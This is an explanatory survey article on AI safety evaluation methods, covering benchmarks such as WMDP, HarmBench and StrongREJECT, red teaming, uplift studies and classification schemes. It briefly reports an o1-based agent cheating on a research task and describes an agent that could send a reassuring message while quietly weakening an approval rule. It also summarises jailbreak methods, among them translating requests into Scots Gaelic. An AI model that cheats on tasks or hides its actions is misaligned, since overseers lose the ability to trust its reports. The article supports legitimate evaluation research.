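# Types of AI safety evaluation: benchmarks, leaderboards, agent tests, red teaming, uplift studies and toolkits

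## What a safety evaluation is

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test that gathers evidence about an AI model's potential for harm. AI companies test their own models, and government institutes and independent research groups also run evaluations, often in the weeks before a release. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and respond to requests with text, computer code or commands. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field's methods, says an evaluation needs a specific property or risk to examine, a method for gathering evidence about it, and a way to analyse that evidence and draw a conclusion. For example, sending the same 500 requests to every new version of a chatbot and counting the alarming replies by a rule fixed in advance is an evaluation, while coaxing out one alarming reply only produces an anecdote.

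### Models and systems

A bare model takes in text and produces text. It consists of an architecture and its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The public usually uses a system, which combines the model with the company's standing instructions, filters that scan requests and replies for dangerous content, and perhaps a web search tool or a place to run code. An evaluation result for one does not carry over to the other, because a filter may block an answer that the bare model would give, and a search tool may supply a fact that the bare model lacks.

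Even "the model" can be ambiguous. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, notes that one model may exist in many versions with different tools, safeguards and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). Testers often want a version that the public never sees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asks developers for both the version that will go on sale and a "helpful only" version, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work. Comparing the two shows how much difference the refusal training makes. A report that a model "passed" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version the testers used and what tools and safeguards it had.

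### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers make it perform at its best. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do under ordinary conditions. A safeguard test measures whether trained refusals, filters and similar barriers prevent harmful use.

Grey and Segerie illustrate the first distinction with a model that can write malicious code but does so only when someone tells it to. A coding test would reveal the ability but miss the tendency. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) draw the same contrast between how a model *could* behave in the real world and how it *would* behave. The European Commission's list of capabilities includes offensive hacking, long-term planning and operating without supervision. Its list of propensities includes discriminatory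 bias, a tendency to make things up, and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals.

In practice, a model's knowledge and honesty are hard to measure separately. Grey and Segerie point out that a model gives true answers only if it has the right information and tends to report it, so its truthfulness score may improve because it knows more, not because it is more honest.

Testers generally look for a model's maximum capability before the developer adds safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers. They test the safeguards afterwards, and again whenever the developer changes the training data, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger product. Good safeguard tests include attempts to defeat the safeguards. Under the European Commission text, companies should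 check their protections against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and against fine-tuning by an attacker.

The distinction matters when, for example, a chatbot declines to explain a dangerous procedure. The model may be unable to explain it, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have caught the request. These look much the same from outside but offer very different protection. If a thief copies the model's weights, a filter on the company's servers no longer helps, but the model's inability still does. Trained refusal counts as a tendency of the model when ordinary users encounter it and as a safeguard when an attacker tries to defeat it.

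Grey and Segerie's third category is "control", which covers whether safety measures still work when the AI itself tries to get around them. Stopping a person from misusing the AI is a different problem, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Six things that go by the name of evaluation

Leaderboards present results and toolkits produce them. The other four items are ways of gathering evidence.

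- A **static benchmark** is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, much like an exam paper that every model gets.
- A **leaderboard** is a public ranking of models by one or more scores.
- An **agent evaluation** gives a model tools, lets it take a series of actions, and judges it on what it did. The software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which it acts is its scaffold.
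- **Red teaming** is an adversarial search for failures, in which the testers, often specialists in the relevant danger, adapt to what they find.
- A **human uplift study** is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without one.
- A **toolkit** is reusable software for writing, running, scoring and logging evaluations. The AI Security Institute built one, called Inspect, and made it freely available.

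These types of evaluation overlap. A fixed collection of agent tasks with automatic scoring is both a benchmark and an agent evaluation, and the AI Security Institute classes agent tests as automated capability tests. Evaluations of the same type can also measure different things. A benchmark can consist of biology questions, which measure knowledge, or harmful requests, which measure how often a model refuses. Red teamers can test either a model's abilities or its defences.

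### Terms that recur in every format

A **threat model** states who might cause which harm, with what resources and by what steps. For example, it might describe a person with a paid chatbot account and no scientific training who tries to grow a pathogen. A well-funded group that has stolen a model's weights would need a separate threat model. The choice of threat model affects even small details of the test. When the concern is an inexperienced person, the AI Security Institute recommends prompts that reflect inexperience, perhaps copied from recorded conversations with such users. An expert's well-phrased questions would suit a different threat model. The European Commission prefers the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in computer security.

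A **baseline** is a reference score used to interpret a model's score. A model's 60% on a virology quiz is alarming if specialists get 40%, but not if undergraduates get 80%. The comparison group may be experts, novices or earlier models, depending on the threat model. Human baselines also depend on how much time participants have, whether they can search the internet, and whether they have a reason to try hard.

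The **grader** is the rule, person or model that decides whether an answer or action counts as a success. For a multiple-choice question, a simple program can compare the chosen letter with the correct one. For a written laboratory plan, a second language model might mark the text against a biologist's checklist. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises checking automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they set out to measure.

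**Elicitation** is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance, for instance by letting it run code before it answers a statistics question. Too little effort understates what the model can do, but testers can also overstate it by tuning their prompts on the same questions they report, since the prompts may fit only those questions. The network's guidance therefore suggests a three-way split. Testers explore by hand with two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on roughly 70–80% of the set, and report results only from the remaining 20–30%, which they leave untouched until the end. A success demonstrates a capability, but even after careful elicitation, a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or tool.

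The remaining terms describe ways a score can mislead. **Construct validity** is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A quiz on virology facts has low construct validity as a test of laboratory skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies four parts of a benchmark where validity can fail: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model that had memorised the answers would get full marks, and the claim that its score showed reasoning would be false.

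**Internal validity** is the degree to which a result is accurate within the test's own setting. If rewording the questions changes the score a lot, part of the score reflects the wording. Using too few questions, or running a model only once when its answers vary between runs, also lowers internal validity.

**External validity** is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but users can remove its safeguards with cheap fine-tuning, so the result is a poor guide to the risk after release.

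Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity, whereas the network's guidance treats them as related but separate. Separating them is useful because a test can have one without the other. For example, a quiz may predict very well how a model will answer quiz questions in ordinary use without measuring skill at the lab bench.

### One question in four formats

Many of the field's most serious tests examine, in some form, whether a model could help someone without training do dangerous biological work. A safety framework published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists among its hazards a model that enables a non-specialist to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon. It separately lists a model that helps experts develop a weapon of the greatest severity. The two hazards need different tests, because a step-by-step tutorial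 that greatly improves a novice's chances may be useless to an expert.

Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, because that would mean attempting one. They use proxies instead, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a guide for policymakers. The guide narrows the broad concern to outcomes that someone could observe, such as whether the model can supply technically sound protocols for making a dangerous biological agent, and whether such help makes a real difference to a bad actor's plan. A score on biology questions is evidence about the first, and the time a person saves in planning is evidence about the second. Neither measures the risk itself, and a model could do well on the questions while adding nothing to what a search engine already offers.

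Each format tests the question differently. Benchmark writers would set a fixed list of questions about laboratory methods and count the model's correct answers. Builders of an agent evaluation would give the model the kind of software that biologists use, assign it a harmless project with the same steps as a dangerous one, and check the finished work. In red teaming, biologists would press the model for help with a scenario, reword their requests after each refusal, and judge whether the advice would work. Researchers running an uplift study would recruit novices, give some of them the model and the others only web search, and compare how many in each group complete the steps of a safe stand-in protocol. Only the uplift researchers would observe novices at work, while evaluators using the other formats would have to infer what a person could do with the model from how it performs.

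### From shared benchmarks to testing before release

Benchmarks, the oldest of these formats, come from ordinary AI research. In 1998 researchers released MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, all the same size and centred in the frame, with different writers supplying the training and test images. Two teams that reported 95% and 98% could be sure their scores measured the same thing. ImageNet followed in 2009 with 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Language researchers adopted the practice with GLUE in 2018 and, in 2020, MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. Grey and Segerie describe a cycle in which models master one benchmark and researchers build a harder one.

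Tests for harm came later and used the same methods. TruthfulQA (2021) checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods. MACHIAVELLI (2023) uses text adventure games to measure deception and power-seeking. WMDP (2024) is a set of questions on knowledge that could contribute to biological, chemical or computer attacks. AgentHarm (2024) measures how often AI agents carry out malicious requests.

By then governments had begun testing models themselves. The UK institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, started building its evaluation team in November 2023 and was soon testing models before their release. In its early account, it judged the science too immature for an outside test to certify a system as safe. In spring 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess whether their models had crossed them. That November, governments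 formed an international network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with ten members including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied from 2 August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers starting a year later. Agreement on how to evaluate models has developed more slowly than the law. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

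Government testing in the US and UK depends on the AI companies' consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give the UK institute access to test their new models. It was Anthropic's second such decision within a month.

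Testing should also happen earlier than it used to. The AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. Tests run in the last weeks before release come too late for those risks.

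## How surveys and official documents classify evaluations

The field has no agreed list of evaluation types. Researchers, an industry association and several governments have each drawn up their own, and the same test can appear under a different heading in each. The lists differ mainly because some sort tests by what they measure, others by how testers carry them out, and a few by both.

### Property, method and purpose

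Grey and Segerie classify evaluations by the property measured, the technique used and the framework that turns results into decisions. The property can be capability, propensity or control. Behavioural techniques examine only a model's outputs, while internal techniques examine the computation behind them. Grey and Segerie count both red teaming and fine-tuning a model to bring out an ability as behavioural. One example of a framework is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties further development of a model to its results on tests of hacking, biology and self-replication.

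Grey and Segerie admit that their categories overlap. In one test of AI research skill, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the task, so the run revealed a tendency but left the capability unknown. In control tests, testers deliberately try to bring out a model's strongest abilities and its worst tendencies together. Classifying evaluations by technique also does little to distinguish them for now, since the vast majority are behavioural.

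The Frontier Model Forum lists evaluation methods separately from evaluation objectives. The methods include benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and controlled trials. The objectives include maximal capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies. Trials with people appear in both lists, as controlled trials and as uplift studies.

This makes some sense, because a controlled trial is a way of dividing up participants, and researchers could use one to study something other than uplift, such as whether a chatbot changes people's political views. But uplift doesn't fit well with the other two objectives. Those differ in whether the safeguards are on, and an uplift study can use a model in either state. The Forum's summary table compares only maximal capability and safeguard evaluations.

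CSET divides safety evaluations into two types. Model safety evaluations, which include benchmarks, examine only a model's outputs ("is the model capable?"). Contextual safety evaluations, which include red teaming and uplift studies, examine the model's effects on people or connected systems ("is the model useful?").

How to classify red teaming is debatable. The Forum groups it with tests of the model itself. A red teamer typically finds that a model gave an answer it should have withheld, which is a fact about the model's output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much models amplify people's harmful abilities, supports the Forum's choice. It notes that red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. Without that comparison, red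 teaming can't show whether the model was useful. But CSET is right that red-team results depend on the testers' expertise and even their mood, as in any study that involves people.

Zhang's master's thesis at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), names three main methods for testing misuse: automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials. In effect, these categories sort tests by what people do in them. Nobody takes part in an automated assessment, experts play the attacker in red teaming, and participants attempt the task in an uplift trial. The thesis counts both agent tests and multiple-choice questions as automated assessments.

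Zhang mainly proposes classifying tests by the attacker they assume. The thesis describes attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang read the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they varied widely in how much detail they gave about attackers. The company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some described no attacker at all. Two red-team exercises could be classified the same way under every other scheme and still test for quite different dangers if they assume different attackers.

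### The official lists

The European Commission's Code of Practice splits its methods by when companies use them. Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations, which are part of the risk assessment a company completes before it puts a model on the market. Its examples are question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red teaming and other adversarial testing, human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations, and stand-in tests for classified material. These overlap, since a benchmark can be a question-and-answer set. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. Grey and Segerie classify them as frameworks, alongside company safety policies. Measure 3.2 also calls for open-ended testing to catch behaviour that nobody anticipated.

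Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Its examples include user feedback, incident reports, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and "community-driven model evaluations and public leaderboards". Measures 3.2 and 3.5 are both meant to gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, effects and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). The same set of questions therefore falls under Measure 3.2 when a company runs it before release and under Measure 3.5 when outsiders run it later and publish a ranking. The Code also has a lighter category for checks at set points during development, such as automated evaluations. These checks need not meet the Code's full quality standards.

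The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had a narrower purpose in July 2026. It wanted to say which tests its advice covered. The advice is about automated evaluations, in which nobody directly judges whether each individual answer is correct. It leaves out:

- red-team and safeguard testing
- agentic evaluations
- expert capability assessment, in which specialists judge professional-level work
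- propensity evaluations
- human uplift studies
- "open-world" evaluations, an emerging field that the guidance does not define

The network's exclusions work as a statement of scope but would make a poor taxonomy, because most of the excluded tests can be at least partly automated. A program can check an agent's finished work, and the network itself says that some red-team testing, such as counting refusals, can be automated. Propensity is something a tester could measure automatically or by hand. Zhang and the AI Security Institute both count agent tests as automated, so a reader who took the network's exclusions as definitions would wrongly conclude that agent tests are not.

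### Finer divisions among benchmarks

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety benchmarks on three axes: whether they test a model or an agent, whether the exchange has one turn or several, and whether the environment is simulated or executable, meaning that actions really run programs or change files. HarmBench tests whether models follow harmful instructions by scoring their replies to single prompts. The text games in MACHIAVELLI take many turns in a simulated world. Cybench gives agents hacking problems to solve in a working command line.

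Three two-way axes allow eight combinations, but Bisconti and colleagues describe only three groups of benchmarks. The axes seem to be correlated, because a benchmark that tests an agent usually gives it several turns and something to act on. The distinction between model and agent matters most for safety. An agent can write a reassuring message while it weakens an approval rule or changes a table of access rights, and a test that covers only the message will miss this. Models also sometimes write something alarming without changing anything.

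*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) covers only agent safety and classifies benchmarks along six axes: where the adversarial pressure comes from, how realistic the environment is, what the agent can do, how the scoring works, how finely the test judges behaviour, and whether the score counts useful work as well as safety, which distinguishes a careful agent from one that does nothing.

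They also checked whether tests labeled "agent safety benchmark" agree with each other. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings, which scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Some disagreement was to be expected because the benchmarks covered three different risks: carrying out harmful requests, obeying malicious instructions hidden in data, and breaking constraints in pursuit of a goal. Even so, a model's good rank on one agent safety benchmark is very weak evidence of how it will rank on another.

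### How often researchers use each format

Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, come closest to a count. They labelled more than 125 papers on eleven dimensions and grouped them into six "paradigms", counting a few papers twice.

| Paradigm | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems on standard tasks | 72 | 57% |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 18 | 14% |
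| Construct-oriented | Infer an underlying ability, often with methods from psychology | 15 | 12% |
| Evals | Look for unsafe behaviour, often by red teaming | 13 | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Seek guarantees, as in software engineering | 10 | 7.9% |
| Real-world impact | Measure effects in use, often through trials with people | 4 | 3.2% |

These figures are only a rough guide to AI safety testing. The survey covers AI evaluation in general, including image classifiers and self-driving cars, and Burden and colleagues chose papers partly for variety. The survey also counts only papers, while companies do much of their red teaming in-house and describe it in the system cards that accompany their models. Benchmarks therefore probably make up a smaller share of safety testing than of the literature. The survey dates from February 2025, before most of the growth in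 agent testing. Li and colleagues found two agent safety benchmarks from 2023 and forty in total by early 2026, with the sharpest growth in 2025.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, the largest category of evaluation. Of these, 170 test for risks that researchers already understand, using triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of anticipated risks, five address documented machine-learning problems that safety testers usually overlook, and two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, so a rude reply and a weapon recipe count the same if both are failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

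Even this count depends on the definition of a benchmark. The 33 include GPTFuzz and WildTeaming, which search for new jailbreaks, a method many testers would call automated red teaming. None of these surveys reports how often developers use each format before a release, which is probably the figure a policymaker would want most.

### One study under every scheme

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems from eight benchmarks. Novices who used language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those who used internet search only. The researchers also ran models on the problems without a human user. The schemes classify this experiment as follows.

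| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the experiment goes |
|---|---|---|
| Grey and Segerie | Property, technique, framework | Capability, through a behavioural technique |
| Frontier Model Forum | Method and objective | Controlled trial and uplift study; the model-only runs are benchmark evaluations |
| CSET | Model alone or effects in context | Contextual; the model-only runs are model evaluations |
| Zhang's thesis | What people do in the test | Human uplift trial |
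| European Commission | Before or after release | Uplift study by method (Measure 3.2), but outside research on released models by timing (Measure 3.5) |
| International Network | Inside or outside its advice | Outside, except for the models' own answers to fixed questions |
| Bisconti and colleagues | Model or agent, turns, environment | No place for human participants |
| Burden and colleagues | Goals, methods and research culture | Real-world impact, with items from benchmarking and the safety aim of evals |

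Two of the experiment's eight benchmarks consist of agentic tasks. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which is evidence about safeguards as well as uplift. Someone counting studies by type could reasonably put this one under uplift, benchmarks, agents or safeguards, and two surveys that classified it differently would report different totals for the same literature.

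The schemes can also put very different studies in the same category. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices did physical laboratory work. Access to language models did not improve the main outcome, but too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to settle whether access helps. Under the Forum's, CSET's and Zhang's headings, this trial and a study in which people only answered biology questions would both be human uplift studies. A reader worried about bioweapons needs to know which of these tasks the participants did.

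### Why the lists mix methods with properties

Part of the reason is that the names describe different aspects of an evaluation. "Benchmark" refers to an instrument, "red teaming" to a way of working, "agent evaluation" to the thing being tested, "propensity evaluation" to a property, and "uplift study" to an effect. One test can therefore fit several of these names. For example, a benchmark of agent tasks is also a propensity evaluation if it records how often the agent deceives its user.

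Burden and colleagues trace the confusion to research communities that developed separately. They note that regulators use "capability evaluation" to mean testing whether a system is safe to release, while businesses use it to mean testing whether the system can do a job. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks.

Whether overlap between categories causes problems also depends on what the list is for. The Code offers examples for companies to choose from, so overlap between "benchmarks" and "task-based evaluations" does no harm there. It may even help, since a company can't easily argue that its test fits neither category. Overlap causes more problems when people treat a list as a checklist. A developer that reports a benchmark, an agent evaluation and an automated capability test may have run one test and described it three ways. Another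 developer may report only red teaming but have examined both the model's abilities and its safeguards.

*Eval Factsheets* (2025) provides a form for describing an evaluation instead of assigning it a type. The form has five parts: context (who made the evaluation and when), scope (what it measures), structure (where the data come from), method (how testers run it) and alignment (how reliable, valid and robust it is). This suits mixed studies such as the novice experiment much better than a single label. However, "alignment" is a confusing term here because the field already uses it for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

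### Where leaderboards and toolkits fit

The Code's list is the only official one that includes leaderboards, and it puts them under monitoring. The other lists can reasonably omit them because a leaderboard usually presents scores that a benchmark has already produced. Yu and colleagues treat leaderboards as part of the social side of benchmarking, saying that they recognise achievement and encourage competition. A leaderboard is closer to a separate evaluation method when it collects new evidence, for instance through public votes on pairs of answers.

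The network's glossary lists toolkits under "evaluation framework / software" and gives Inspect and Moonshot as examples. A toolkit is software for running evaluations, not a type of evaluation. Zhang and colleagues used Inspect to put the fixed questions to the models, but it could also have run an agent test or counted refusals.

The word "framework" is also ambiguous. In the network's glossary it means software. Grey and Segerie use it for policies that connect results to decisions, and in the Code it means the document in which a company sets out how it manages risk. A company that says it has adopted "an evaluation framework" could mean that it has installed a free program or that it has committed to halting a release.

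### Conflicting definitions of "uplift"

Conflicting definitions matter most for "uplift", because companies and governments use the term when they decide whether a model is too dangerous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects four usages. RAND, a research institute, uses the word for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK institute uses it for the help that a bad actor might get with a harmful real-world task. Anthropic also focuses on dangerous uses, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, but does not define how to measure uplift. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one version of a model to the next.

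Organisations define "uplift" differently. OpenAI would count a new model scoring 20 points more than its predecessor on a biology test, even if no person had used the model. If an office worker finished a report faster with the model's help, RAND would call it uplift and the UK institute would not. The word also implies improvement, but a trial may find no effect or a harmful one. The paper therefore proposes the more neutral name "AI evaluation RCT", for a randomised controlled trial that measures what access to AI causes. This name is clearer but narrower. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 participants in their science and engineering group, but the ten in the other group alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern, so only part of their experiment would qualify.

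*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, and that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for them because regulators do not currently face a go-or-no-go decision that needs a single answer. Detailed description is useful for learning how AI helps, but companies probably do face such decisions. Zhang's thesis describes their safety policies as if-then commitments, in which crossing a capability threshold triggers specific safeguards. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company needs an estimate of how much the model helps.

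"Red teaming" is also used inconsistently. CSET warns that the term has taken on many meanings. Its own explainer cites a 2024 RAND experiment on planning biological attacks as an uplift study, but RAND called it a "red-team study" in the title, so a title search for uplift studies would miss it.

People disagree even about what counts as one evaluation. The network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and a group of these sets a "testing run", and notes that others call the set a "benchmark" and the whole activity the "evaluation". A developer that reports twelve evaluations may therefore have given a model twelve sets of tasks in one session, or carried out twelve separate investigations.

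## Static benchmarks

A static benchmark fixes its items and scoring rule in advance, so anyone who has the items can easily repeat the test. The meaning of a score depends on choices the benchmark's builders made before any model took the test.

### From a worry to a score

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) illustrates the decisions builders have to make about each of Bean and colleagues' four parts of a benchmark: phenomenon, task, metric and claim. Writing the items takes enough work to count as a separate step.

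*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, with a threat model for each field to narrow the scope. The biological threat model follows an attacker through planning, then designing, building and testing a biological agent, and concentrates on agents that could start a pandemic.

The benchmark uses questions with four possible answers because a program can mark them without human help. This format limits what the benchmark can measure, since recognising the right step in a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and neither involves laboratory work.

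A public set of dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so the team asked about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is close to it or forms one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more checked the biology and chemistry sets for sensitive content. The work cost over $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions, but more recent evaluations use 3,668. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) breaks these down into 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security.

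The metric is accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. Random guessing scores 25%, so a score of 30% shows very little knowledge of what the test covers. Every metric needs a baseline like this, and the baseline can be surprisingly high. R-Judge, for example, tests whether models can classify records of an AI agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 out of 1, and five of the 21 models scored lower than that.

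Li, Pan and colleagues rightly draw a stronger conclusion from low scores than from high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. To check whether the public questions were a fair proxy for more dangerous ones, they also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which is decent evidence that the proxy works for knowledge, although two models is a small sample.

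WMDP is also used to test "unlearning", which is training that tries to erase chosen knowledge from a model. The team's method cut one model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, while its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. The method also removed a good deal of introductory virology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that a lower score does not show that the hazardous ability is completely or permanently gone.

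Recent models that haven't undergone unlearning score high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 78.2% on the chemistry questions for GLM-5.3 and 77% for Kimi K3, two of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores for two older models, 86.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Beam itself scored 62.4% on chemistry. Its developers call this "limited" capability, which seems to understate a score two and a half times the guessing rate.

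### Scoring refusals

In a refusal benchmark, which consists of harmful requests, the hard part is the grader, because models reply in free text.

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a set of harmful requests and a standard way to compare attacks on models. Its first comparison tested 18 automated attack methods against 33 models. The requests cover subjects from cybercrime to chemical and biological harm. Some are set in a realistic context, which makes jailbreaks much more likely to succeed, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026). A language model trained for the purpose labels each reply as harmful or not. The main score is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack obtained a harmful reply.

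Many early jailbreak studies counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 that came from simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. They got mostly empty or incoherent replies. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests and a grader that looks for useful help. A language model records whether the tested model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The grader then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

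score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Any refusal scores 0. A reply that complies and is rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores 0.5, the average of its rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25. Rambling nonsense scores close to 0 even if the model never refused.

To test StrongREJECT's grader, the researchers hired five people to rate 1,361 replies and compared the median human rating for each reply with the automatic scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484 on average, HarmBench's classifier by 0.013 and StrongREJECT's by 0.012. Published refusal rates can therefore differ a lot just because they come from different graders. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, which helps explain why so many attacks counted as successful produce useless answers.

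AILuminate grades the safety of AI systems from Poor to Excellent. Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren (2025) introduced version 1.0 in *AILuminate* for MLCommons, an industry consortium. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), more than 100 researchers and engineers had worked on problems in an earlier version that could have given users a false sense of safety. Specialised models decide which replies break a written standard, and the share of violations determines the grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the grades are generally relative to the safety of two existing systems, so a reader who sees "Very Good" still needs the violation rate to know how often the system fails.

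Top models do well on these tests when nobody tries to jailbreak them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says several earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, but that jailbreak attempts lowered the safety performance of every model tested. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones.

### How much of a score is luck

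Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 90%. If the 200 are a random sample from a large pool of possible questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or four percentage points. The model's accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The margins in the Code World Model report are wider for tests with fewer questions. Llama 4 Maverick's biology score has a margin of 1.8 points on 1,273 questions, while its chemistry score, 76.5%, has a margin of 4.2 points on 408. GLM-5.3's 78.2% is therefore too close to Maverick's score to show that the newer model knows more chemistry. When two models answer the same questions, testers can compare them more precisely question by question, which removes the luck of which questions the builders picked.

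The formula doesn't work if a model never fails, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose a model refuses all of 300 harmful requests. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives roughly the same figure. At a 1% failure rate, a service that received 100,000 such requests a day would give about 1,000 harmful replies a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that seeing no failures does not establish reliability.

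The same arithmetic applies to a company's own limits. xAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry requests. Testing a model on about 60 such requests without it answering any would support a claim that it meets this limit. The limit is loose, though. If a model answered exactly 1 request in 20, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

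Both calculations also assume that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, which is rarely true. Attackers, for example, look for the prompts that work. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. They suggest combining failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use. In their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

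### How researchers build benchmarks in practice
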